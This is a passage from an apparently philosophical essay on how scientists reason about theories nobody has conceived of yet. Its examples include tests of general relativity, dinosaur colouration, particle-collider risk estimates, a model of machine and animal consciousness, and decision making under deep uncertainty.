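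The 0.3 falls to zero. The probability of general relativity rises from 0.5 to 0.5/0.6 (83%) if theories of other kinds could not have produced the result, and to 0.5/0.7 (71%) if all of them would have. We can calculate this without formulating any of the unknown theories, though we still have to choose the priors.

The theories that survive can be very different from general relativity. In the 1970s Will and Nordtvedt devised one in which γ and β are both exactly 1, so it agrees with general relativity about light and Mercury, but α₂ is not zero. Physicists studied many such theories mainly to show that they were possible. In other theories an extra field fades as the universe evolves. Will reports estimates that this would make γ differ from 1 today by between a few times 10⁻⁷ and about 10⁻⁵, mostly too little for the Cassini measurement to detect.

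Such theories could still differ greatly from general relativity inside neutron stars or in the distant past. *Constraining the Cosmological Evolution of Post-Newtonian Parameters with Gravitational Wave Signals* (2025) reports the first limit on how β has changed over cosmic time, but this limit rests on four data points and is far looser than Solar System limits.

So the survey supports a claim about weak gravity much better than it supports general relativity as a whole. We can be confident that the right theory, whatever it is, gives almost the same results as general relativity in the Solar System, but less confident that spacetime is as Einstein described it.

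Even the claim that ten parameters are enough rests on assumptions, which Will calls reasonable, about the kinds of correction that can occur. The framework applies strictly only if any extra field has a range that is long compared with the size of the system. It also doesn't directly cover theories that aren't metric. *A viable relativistic scalar theory of gravitation* (2023) describes one such theory, in which gravity is a field in flat spacetime. Calculating the theory's parameters required adapting the framework, and the paper concludes that the theory can pass all the classical tests of general relativity.

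### Norton on why one theory wins

John Norton thinks that evidence tends to single out one theory even when nobody has surveyed the possible theories. In his *material theory of induction*, facts about the subject make an inference good, rather than a universal rule such as inference to the best explanation. The more facts a theory's supporters have established, the more they can infer.

In *The Uniqueness of Domain-Specific Inductive Logics*, Norton (2021) argues that this makes competition between theories unstable. A theory with a small advantage gives scientists more facts to reason from, which they can use to find further support for it. Supporters of the weaker theory have to explain the same evidence with special assumptions, which weaken their theory even more.

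One of his examples is the dispute between the big bang theory and the steady state theory, which holds that the universe expands but always looks much the same because new matter keeps forming. In 1965 Arno Penzias and Robert Wilson announced that they had detected faint radiation from space. Big bang theorists had predicted something like it, but the detection gave them only a small advantage, because Penzias and Wilson had measured a single wavelength, 7.4 cm, and nobody yet knew whether the radiation had the full spectrum that a hot early universe would have left behind.

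Steady state theorists tried to explain the cosmic background radiation in other ways. One proposal was that space is slightly opaque, and absorbs and re-emits radiation until it has the right spectrum. But the necessary opacity would have hidden distant radio sources that astronomers could see. Another proposal, that iron whiskers in space absorb and re-emit starlight in the same way, also failed. Meanwhile, further measurements, especially by the COBE satellite launched in 1989, matched the big bang prediction. Norton estimates that deciding between the theories took about three decades.

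Norton also has a more general argument. If two theories disagree about the facts, some possible observation must be able to separate them, or else their disagreement lies outside empirical science. Diligent scientists should therefore be able to break any tie eventually. (He allows that archaeology and other historical sciences may be exceptions, since the evidence that would settle a question may no longer exist.)

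This is also the basis of his answer to Stanford. Norton says that an unconceived alternative may be better supported than the theory we favour, but that this doesn't stop the best-supported theory from being unique. Only a tie for best-supported theory would threaten uniqueness, and further evidence could break the tie.

This is a reasonable defence of uniqueness, but it does not address Stanford's worry, because the process Norton describes can only select from theories that somebody has proposed.

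That process could also make a false theory harder to replace once it is accepted. Norton points out that the discovery of Neptune at first made unseen matter the natural explanation for Mercury's orbit too. He also says that once the big bang theory had strong support, cosmologists readily accepted *inflation*, a brief period of extremely fast expansion in the early universe. Inflation was meant to explain how the early universe could have reached a uniform temperature, but Norton notes that doubts remain about whether it does.

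### Constraints from the theory next door

A new theory may also have to fit what scientists know in neighbouring fields. Muntean (2022), in *Thinning the Jungle of "Unconceived Alternatives"*, argues that this requirement rules out some alternatives before anyone thinks of them. For example, a theory of light and a theory of electromagnetic waves may each have unconceived alternatives that fit the evidence in their own field. Once Maxwell proposed that light is an electromagnetic wave, an acceptable theory of light also had to agree with experiments on electricity and magnetism. Some alternatives that explained the optical evidence would have failed this test.

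Muntean thinks that expecting to unify two theories can have a similar effect even before anyone succeeds. For instance, if physicists expect to combine quantum mechanics with general relativity, they can reject alternatives to either theory that conflict with what they know from the other.

He distinguishes four ways in which scientists can fail to conceive of a theory. They may lack the right objects, the right properties, or both, or they may have both and fail to combine them. His argument covers only the last case, and he accepts that the others are more common in the history of science. The argument is therefore least useful against the kind of revolution that Stanford expects, in which scientists need concepts that nobody has yet. He also states his main formal result without proving it.

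A further difficulty is that a theory in a neighboring field may have unconceived alternatives too. In the 1860s the physicist William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, calculated from the flow of heat out of the Earth that the Earth was probably between 20 million and 400 million years old. Darwin's theory of gradual evolution seemed to need more time. Physics was the better-established science, so the demand for consistency counted against Darwin, but the Earth is about 4.5 billion years old. Thomson had assumed that heat moves through the Earth's interior only by conduction, and he did not know about radioactivity.

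Stanford anticipated this kind of problem in *Exceeding Our Grasp*, in a passage that Muntean quotes. Stanford argues that researchers in fundamental science often accept the assumptions that narrow the range of candidate theories *because* they have failed to think of the alternatives. Iranzo made a similar complaint about using background theories to defend IBE.

The history of the gravity framework gives this some support. Arthur Eddington's original version had only two parameters, β and γ. According to Damour, physicists developed the fuller versions while studying particular classes of alternative theory. Eddington's version had no parameter for a theory in which gravity depends on the laboratory's speed through the universe. Physicists may have missed other kinds of correction in the same way.

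But some of these assumptions have much better support than others. In 1986 Ephraim Fischbach and colleagues reanalysed old experiments and proposed a fifth force, about 1% as strong as gravity and with a range of a few hundred metres, that would make different materials fall at different rates. Such a force would have contradicted the assumption that gravity affects all matter alike. Over the next four years, according to Will, experimenters found that any such force with a range between one metre and ten kilometres could be at most a thousandth to a millionth as strong as gravity.

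Anyone who proposes a non-metric theory today has to explain why experimenters have seen no sign of its difference from metric theories. Thomson had no comparable test of how heat moves inside the Earth. Stanford's reply therefore seems stronger against constraints that scientists accept only because they have no better theory than against those they have tested directly.

### Searching by machine

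A computer can search more possibilities than people can, and might not share their habits of thought. Spelda and Stritecky's *What Can Artificial Intelligence Do for Scientific Realism?* (2020) proposed using *generative adversarial networks* to look for what scientists have missed. In such a network, one program learns to produce artificial data while another tries to distinguish it from real data. Spelda and Stritecky hoped that the first program would produce phenomena nobody had considered, which scientists could then take into account when building theories. Scientists would still have to come up with the theories themselves. Many of the paper's examples also came from programs trained on simulations based on accepted theories, such as the standard model of cosmology, so their output mainly shows what those theories allow. The example closest to producing new theories was a 2018 program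 that generated new members of a known class of supersymmetric models.

Machine searches have since found good options that experts had missed. Krenn and Champion (2026), in *Philosophy of Autonomous Science*, describe an AI system that produced more than a dozen designs for gravitational-wave detectors. In theory, these are more sensitive than those hundreds of researchers had developed over 20 to 30 years. Krenn and colleagues could confirm this by calculation, but after half a year of study they still didn't understand why the designs worked. This is good evidence that a large and capable community can overlook better ideas for decades. The evidence about missing theories is less direct, because known physics is enough to calculate a detector's performance, while a new theory may have to compete with known physics. Krenn and Champion also warn that artificial scientists could have blind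 spots. If most scientists in a field used similar systems, they might all miss the same theories, which would add to the narrowing of topics that Hao and colleagues found.

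## Judging claims that are hard to test

In 1976 two American spacecraft landed on Mars and looked for life. In one experiment, a lander added a radioactive nutrient to some soil, and the soil gave off radioactive carbon dioxide, as soil containing microbes would. Heating the soil to 160°C stopped the reaction, which also suggested that something alive had caused it. But when the lander added more nutrient several days later, the soil did not release another burst of gas, and some of the gas already released began to disappear. *Methodological and Epistemic Differences between Historical Science and Experimental Science* (Cleland, 2002) uses the episode to show what can go wrong when scientists have to plan every experiment in advance. Nobody had expected these results, and the landers could not run the further tests needed to explain them. Most scientists attributed the results to an oxidising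 chemical in the soil, but two of the original investigators kept insisting that they had found life. In 2008 another lander found perchlorate salts in Martian soil, which gave chemists a new possible explanation for the results.

Scientists use tests to eliminate wrong theories, and a surprising result can also prompt them to think of a new one. When they can run few tests, they keep wrong theories for longer and have fewer chances to notice that they are missing a better one. Their probabilities also stay close to their priors, so their conclusions depend more on the prior they give the catch-all, the hypothesis that none of the theories they have considered is true. That prior is largely a guess.

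People who have to plan for the future often face an extreme version of this problem. According to *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty*, from the American research organisation RAND, *deep uncertainty* exists when the experts or the parties to a decision don't know, or can't agree on, which models to use, what probabilities to assign or how to value the outcomes. The term also covers cases in which nobody can list the possible outcomes.

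### Traces of the deep past

Geologists and palaeontologists can't rerun the past, so they compare explanations of the traces it left. They look for what Cleland calls a *smoking gun*, a trace that shows that one of the available hypotheses is clearly the best explanation. Before 1980, for example, the proposed causes of the dinosaurs' extinction included disease, climate change, volcanoes and an asteroid. That year Luis and Walter Alvarez reported that a thin layer of rock from the time of the extinction contained about thirty times the usual amount of iridium. This metal is rare in the Earth's crust but more common in its mantle and in asteroids, so volcanoes and an asteroid became the leading candidates. Other researchers then found that the layer contained quartz altered by a violent shock. Such quartz turns up elsewhere only in impact craters and at the sites of nuclear explosions, and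 most geologists concluded that a large asteroid had struck the Earth.

Cleland is optimistic about finding such traces because of what the philosopher David Lewis called the *asymmetry of overdetermination*. Most events leave many more traces than anyone would need to work out what happened. A broken window leaves dozens of pieces of glass, and a few of them are enough to show that it broke, whereas a single change beforehand could have kept it intact. Similarly, it is much easier not to commit a crime than to remove every footprint, fingerprint and flake of skin afterwards.

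Derek Turner replied in *Local Underdetermination in Historical Science* (2005) that this doesn't guarantee that we can find out what happened, because natural processes destroy information. A ball released from any point on the rim of a bowl comes to rest at the bottom, and nobody can tell from its final position where it started. Turner focused on cases where two serious hypotheses fit the evidence equally well and what we know about how evidence decays suggests that we will never find evidence that favours one over the other. This is a more lasting problem than transient underdetermination. His example was the colour of dinosaurs, which he predicted we would probably never know.

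He had lost the bet by 2010. Scientists had assumed for decades that pigments hardly ever survive fossilisation, according to Scientific American's *Fossil Pigments Reveal the True Colors of Dinosaurs*. In 2006 Jakob Vinther, a graduate student at Yale, noticed tiny round bodies in fossil squid ink that looked just like those in fresh ink. Vinther suspected they were *melanosomes*, the parts of a cell that contain the pigment melanin. Earlier palaeontologists, including Vinther's supervisor, had seen similar bodies in fossils and taken them for bacteria, as Lius recounts in *Debate on Dinosaur Colors Persists After 15 Years*.

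In living birds, melanosomes that contain mostly black pigment are long, and those that contain mostly reddish pigment are round. Vinther examined a feather about 100 million years old that still had black and white bands, and found melanosomes only in the black bands, whereas bacteria would presumably have been in both. Vinther's team then sampled 29 feathers from *Anchiornis*, a small winged dinosaur, and concluded that it had been mostly grey, with black-and-white wings and a reddish-brown crest.

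Palaeontologists had owned fossil feathers since the discovery of *Archaeopteryx* in 1861. So the traces existed, as Cleland argued, but Turner was right that nobody could use them. Nobody had thought that the round bodies might be melanosomes, an unconceived alternative to the accepted view that they were bacteria.

Some palaeontologists still doubt the method. Mary Schweitzer thinks the shape of melanosomes alone can't show what colour a dinosaur was, and Maria McNamara found that heat and pressure like those of fossilisation change their shape. In a 2019 study of feathers, shape predicted colour correctly only 62% of the time, though Vinther says it works well for black and reddish brown. Researchers can also look for chemical remains of the pigment. One team inferred from melanosomes that *Archaeopteryx* had black wing feathers, but another found chemical evidence that the feathers were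 lighter, with black edges and tips.

In *A second look at the colors of the dinosaurs*, Turner (2015) admits his mistake but denies that it supports general optimism. One success doesn't show how often palaeontologists will succeed, and answering one question tends to raise more detailed ones. Dinosaurs probably had four kinds of colour receptor, as birds do, while we have three, so we may learn how a dinosaur would have looked to us without learning how it looked to another dinosaur.

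Turner also considers when it is safe to predict that something will stay unknown. In 2005 he could safely have bet that the methods then available would not reveal dinosaurs' colours. Betting against every future method was riskier, because that included methods nobody had thought of. But he thinks some of those bets are reasonable. For example, we will probably never know exactly how many tyrannosaurs were alive when the asteroid hit, because only a tiny fraction of any species ends up as fossils.

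Currie (2018) is more hopeful in *Rock, Bone, and Ruin*, because scientists who study the past use any method that works and aren't limited to traces. They can investigate how an extinct sabre-toothed animal killed its prey by comparing it with other sabre-toothed animals, or simulate how an extinct sea creature developed. They can also use one past event as evidence about another, such as a worldwide ice age and the burst of new animal life that may have depended on it. In a review of the book, Miyake objects that finding more kinds of evidence is reason for optimism only if the evidence is strong, and that Currie says little about its strength. This is a serious gap, because scientists who support one hypothesis about the past with another also need to ask what alternatives to the second one they have missed.

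Cleland's definition of a smoking gun mentions only the hypotheses that are currently available, so finding one doesn't rule out a better hypothesis. But some traces also restrict the hypotheses nobody has thought of. Any new account of the end of the dinosaurs has to explain the iridium and the shocked quartz, and it is hard to see how it could without an impact. It is less clear that the impact alone caused the extinctions. Patrick Forber and Eric Griffith argued in 2011 that the data could not yet rule out a contribution from volcanoes or other geological processes. We should be more confident that an asteroid struck than that we know everything that killed the dinosaurs.

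### The chance that a safety argument is wrong

A catastrophe that has never happened leaves no traces to examine, so scientists have to estimate its probability mostly from theory. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that such an estimate assumes that the argument behind it is sound. Let X be the catastrophe and A the claim that the argument is sound. A report that puts the risk at one in a billion has estimated P(X | A), but people deciding whether to take the risk need P(X). By the rules of probability,

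P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not-A) × P(not-A)

Suppose the argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and the catastrophe has a probability of one in ten thousand if it is. Then

P(X) = 10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻³ ≈ 1.01 × 10⁻⁷

The second term is a hundred times the report's estimate, so nearly all of the risk comes from the possibility of a flaw. A much smaller estimate would hardly lower P(X). According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the physicist Michelangelo Mangano once spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ that black holes from the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) would cause a disaster. If that figure replaced the report's estimate and the second term stayed the same, P(X) would still be 10⁻⁷.

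The claim that the argument is flawed resembles the catch-all hypothesis, since it covers many possibilities that nobody has described.

Ord and colleagues think that one in a thousand is, if anything, too low for the chance of a flaw. One statistical study estimated that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals, and many flawed papers do not warrant retraction. The mistake may be in the calculation, in the model of the particular case or in the underlying theory. For example, the designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test expected an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model ignored the contribution of lithium-7. Thomson's mistake about the age of the Earth was partly in the theory. Checking the arithmetic more carefully would not have prevented either mistake.

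Ord and colleagues argue that if a report puts a risk at one in a billion, the possibility of a flaw in the report should raise our estimate of the risk. A flaw could also mean that the risk is lower than the report says, but there is almost no room below one in a billion and a great deal above. By the same reasoning, a possible flaw should lower an estimate that is very close to 1.

They also apply the argument to themselves. Even if there were a 90% chance that they were wrong and we should take the report's estimate at face value, the probability in the example would be

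0.9 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.1 × 1.01 × 10⁻⁷ ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁸

which is still eleven times the report's figure.

### Particle colliders

Their main example is the safety of particle colliders. Some people feared that a collider might produce *strangelets*, hypothetical lumps of matter that could convert the Earth into more strangelets. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened in New York State, physicists argued that cosmic rays cause similar collisions throughout the universe, and that if these produced dangerous strangelets, we would see stars destroyed. They put the risk below two in a billion per year of operation. Their argument had about 30 steps, so if each had a one-in-ten-thousand chance of containing a mistake, the argument had about a 0.3% chance of containing at least one.

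After the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out a flaw in the argument that it was safe. The Earth's survival is weaker evidence than it seems, because people can only find themselves on a planet that has survived. They corrected for this and put the risk below one in a trillion per year. The new limit was lower than the old one, so a flaw in a safety argument doesn't necessarily mean there is a danger.

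Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano gave three arguments that black holes made at the LHC would not endanger the Earth, each meant to hold if the previous one failed. Several theories imply that such black holes would evaporate at once. If they didn't, they would probably keep their electric charge, and charged black holes produced by cosmic rays would already have stopped inside the Earth without harming it. If they were both stable and neutral, any that could consume the Earth quickly would also have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

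Using several arguments can greatly reduce the chance that they all fail. If each of the three had a 1% chance of failing, independently of the others, the chance that all failed would be one in a million. But these arguments share some physics, so a single theory that nobody has thought of might undermine more than one of them.

The hardest number to estimate is P(X | not-A), the probability of disaster if the safety argument is flawed. Ord and colleagues ask how low it would have to be for the LHC to be worth the risk. If people would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths, then with 6.5 billion people alive at the time, the overall probability of disaster would have to be below about 1.5 × 10⁻⁷. If the argument had a one-in-ten-thousand chance of being flawed, P(X | not-A) would have to be below 0.15%. Ord and colleagues think it would be too bold to assume a figure that low without further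 argument, and that the safety report should not have been the final assessment of the risk.

That is a fair criticism of the report, but it gives little reason to think the collider was dangerous. Many flaws, such as a slip in one step of a calculation, would leave the conclusion true. P(X | not-A) is roughly the probability a well-informed person would have given disaster without the argument, and a physicist might reasonably have put it far below 0.15%. But nobody can check that judgement against a record of similar cases.

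### Consciousness in animals and machines

Theories of consciousness are hard to test for a different reason. There are plenty of animals and computer programs to examine, but nobody can directly observe whether any of them has experiences. In *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model*, Shiller, Duffy and colleagues (2026) try to estimate the probability that a system is conscious by combining 13 views of consciousness, called *stances*. Some are scientific theories, such as Global Workspace Theory, which holds that a system is conscious if it makes selected information available to many specialised processes at once. Others are more informal, such as the view that something is probably conscious if interacting with it feels like interacting with a person.

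The model works in four steps:

1. Experts estimate the probability that a system has each of 206 observable *indicators*, such as being made of carbon compounds or solving unfamiliar visual puzzles. (Shiller and colleagues supply some of the answers themselves when they are obvious.)
2. The indicators count as evidence for or against 20 broader features, such as intelligence, attention and similarity to living things.
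3. Each stance treats some of these features as evidence of consciousness. Starting from a prior of one in six, the model uses Bayes' rule to calculate a probability for each stance.
4. The model averages the 13 results, giving more weight to stances that a small group of experts found more plausible.

| | Combined probability | Range across the stances |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | 0.85 | 0.60 to 0.96 |
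| Chickens | 0.49 | 0.20 to 0.82 |
| Language models of 2024 | 0.08 | 0.02 to 0.57 |
| ELIZA | 0.006 | up to 0.03 |

ELIZA was a 1960s chatbot that followed fixed scripts. The language models were systems such as GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, which newer models have long since surpassed.

Shiller and colleagues don't endorse these probabilities, because they depend heavily on the prior. With a prior of one half instead of one in six, the probability for humans rises to 0.95. They are more confident in the comparisons. The evidence counts against consciousness in the language models, but much less strongly than in ELIZA, and it counts in favour of consciousness in chickens.

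The averages also depend heavily on the choice of stances. The two most favourable to language models emphasise complex thinking and resemblance to a person, and they give chickens some of their lowest scores. Chickens do best on stances that emphasise biology and having a body, which give language models some of their lowest scores. Adding two or three more stances of either kind could change the averages considerably.

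Shiller and colleagues average across the 13 stances, which in effect assumes that one of them is right. They acknowledge that the list leaves out some existing theories, and that the true theory may be one that nobody has developed. Jeff Sebo and Robert Long consider reserving some probability for such a theory, which they call "Unknown Theory X". Shiller and colleagues decided against adding one because they didn't know what prior to give it or what it would predict about each system, the two numbers that are always missing for the catch-all. They add that their more general stances may stand in for many unknown theories. If consciousness depends on some undiscovered property of brains, for example, similarity to living things may be the best available sign of it.

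But leaving Theory X out doesn't avoid the problem, because it gives the same answer as including it and assuming that it would agree with the average of the others. Suppose instead that it receives 20% of the weight. The probability for the language models is then

0.8 × 0.08 + 0.2 × x

where x is the probability of consciousness according to Theory X. The result lies between 0.06 and 0.26. The 20% is a guess, but the range gives a better idea of how little we know than 0.08 does by itself.

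We know that Theory X, if true, must allow for conscious humans, so it would be a mistake to give x the same value for humans as for chatbots. Shiller and colleagues mention generating a random Theory X for each run of the model, by choosing some of the features and weighting them at random. This would show how sensitive the results are to new combinations of familiar features, but it would not cover a theory based on a feature that nobody has thought of.

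### Valuing outcomes nobody has foreseen

People have to decide how to treat chickens and whether to switch on colliders before they have settled such questions. The usual advice is to choose the action with the highest *expected value*, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. In *Beyond Uncertainty*, Steele and Stefánsson discuss how to reason when there are possibilities we don't know about.

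One approach is to add a catch-all outcome to the list. Suppose that action A has an expected value of 10 if we count only the outcomes we can foresee, and B has an expected value of 6. Each has a 10% chance of leading to something unforeseen. If a and b are the average values of those unforeseen outcomes, then

value of A = 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × a

value of B = 0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × b

A is therefore better unless b exceeds a by more than 36. We can choose A without knowing how good or bad the surprises would be, as long as we are sure that surprises under B would not be that much better than those under A.

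Experience can sometimes help people allow for problems they haven't thought of. A builder whose projects usually cost 20% more than planned can add 20% to the next budget without knowing what will go wrong. But this works only with a record of enough similar projects, and a new kind of collider has no such record.

Another approach is *robust decision making*, in which planners look for a policy that does reasonably well in many scenarios, without first agreeing on how probable each one is. Suppose a city needs a reservoir, and the table gives the total cost of three designs in millions of dollars, including the cost of any water shortages.

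| | Demand falls | Demand stays the same | Demand grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small reservoir | 20 | 45 | 100 |
| Large reservoir | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Small reservoir that engineers can enlarge | 30 | 50 | 80 |

One way to measure robustness is by *regret*, which is how much more a design costs than the best design for the same scenario. The small reservoir's largest regret is 30, when demand grows, and the large one's is 50, when demand falls. The reservoir that engineers can enlarge never has a regret above 10, so it is the most robust of the three, though it isn't the cheapest in any scenario.

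The city can use this rule without a complete list of scenarios, but adding a scenario may change the answer. Suppose someone realises that a new industry could triple the demand for water, in which case the three designs would cost 300, 100 and 220. The largest regrets become 200, 50 and 120, so the large reservoir is now the best choice under the rule. A design that is robust across the listed scenarios may therefore still do badly in one that nobody has listed. The method's main advantage may be that it encourages planners to ask what would make their favourite policy fail, which is a good way to think of new scenarios.

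### Whether we can judge long-run consequences at all

A city's planners care mostly about the next few decades. *Impartial altruists* want to do what is best for everyone their actions affect, including people in the distant future. DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, argues that we can't compare strategies by their total consequences, because so many of those consequences are ones we haven't conceived of. DiGiovanni calls this *unawareness*, and includes a catch-all in the calculation of expected value to allow for it. The argument goes roughly as follows:

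1. To prefer one action to another on impartial grounds, we must expect its total consequences to be better.
2. When the evidence doesn't settle how probable or how valuable some outcomes are, we should have a range of expectations and not a single number.
3. Our evidence about outcomes we are unaware of is so weak that, for any two actions, the range includes both the first being better and the second being better.

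An impartial altruist should therefore suspend judgement about which action is better.

Suppose a project's foreseeable consequences are worth 10, and its unforeseen ones could be worth anything from −1,000 to 1,000. Someone who treats good and bad surprises as equally likely will expect a total of 10 and support the project. According to DiGiovanni's argument, the total ranges from −990 to 1,010, so we can't say whether the project would do more good than harm. They disagree about whether we should treat surprises as cancelling out when we have no idea which way they will go. It isn't obvious that we should. People who try to improve the distant future have repeatedly discovered considerations that made an apparently good action look harmful, and they had no reason beforehand to think that such considerations would balance.

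In *Cluelessness*, a later summary, DiGiovanni sorts disagreements by which premise the critic rejects. *The Train to Arbitraryland* challenges the premise about our evidence. It argues that there seems to be no clear line between decisions we understand well enough to trust a best guess and decisions we understand too crudely to judge, so it is unclear why every attempt to promote the impartial good should belong to the second group. This is a good objection to the claim that we can never make such judgements. But there can be clear cases of both kinds without a sharp line between them, and the total consequences of a present action over millions of years seem clearly too poorly understood to judge.

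*Start with Reasons, Not Global Welfare* accepts that cluelessness is a serious problem but argues that we should assess actions by starting with the reasons for and against them, not with their effect on the welfare of the whole world. A doctor, for instance, has a reason to relieve a patient's pain whether or not anyone can say how this will affect the year 3000. This approach seems right for most ordinary decisions. It helps less when someone is choosing between projects based on their effects on the distant future, since those effects are the reasons they have to weigh.

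Other critics would compare actions only by the consequences we can say something about. This would make decisions possible again, but it needs a principle for deciding which consequences count. Without one, people could reach different verdicts about the same action by dividing up its consequences differently.

### Whether an unknown possibility favours any action

The possibility of something unforeseen applies to every option, including doing nothing, which weakens the argument for caution that people sometimes base on it. Ord and colleagues give the extreme example of dropping a pencil. Nobody can completely rule out that this would somehow destroy the world, but *not* dropping it seems just as likely to do so, so the two possibilities cancel out.

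DiGiovanni would presumably accept that answer for a pencil but not for a large project, where we have conflicting reasons to expect good and bad effects. Yet suspending judgement about a project doesn't favour abandoning it either. On both views, people need a further reason to think the surprises will be worse under one option than the other.

Such reasons exist. The people who worried about the LHC had more than a bare possibility to go on, because they could describe how a black hole or a strangelet might destroy the Earth, and nobody had described how leaving the collider off might do so. An action may also take us further outside past experience than its alternatives, as the first nuclear tests did. And if we can reverse an action, we can respond to an unpleasant surprise before it does its full damage. In the earlier example, if B is reversible and A is not, B might be preferable,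 but only if being reversible makes the surprises under B better by more than 36.

Allowing for unconceived possibilities also makes extreme probabilities less extreme. The one-in-a-billion risk became one in ten million, and the language models' 8% became a range that extends much further above 8% than below it. People should therefore take some very unlikely harms more seriously than they would based on the best available argument alone, at least when the stakes are high. But the same is true of very unlikely benefits. Someone who uses a possible flaw in a safety argument as a reason to stop an experiment should also consider a possible flaw in the argument that the experiment will achieve nothing useful.

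Waiting for more evidence is often sensible because a new theory or test may turn up, as one did for the colours of dinosaurs. Palaeontologists could wait because nothing depended on the answer. Lipton's doctor may not be able to wait, because the patient could die before anyone thinks of a better drug.
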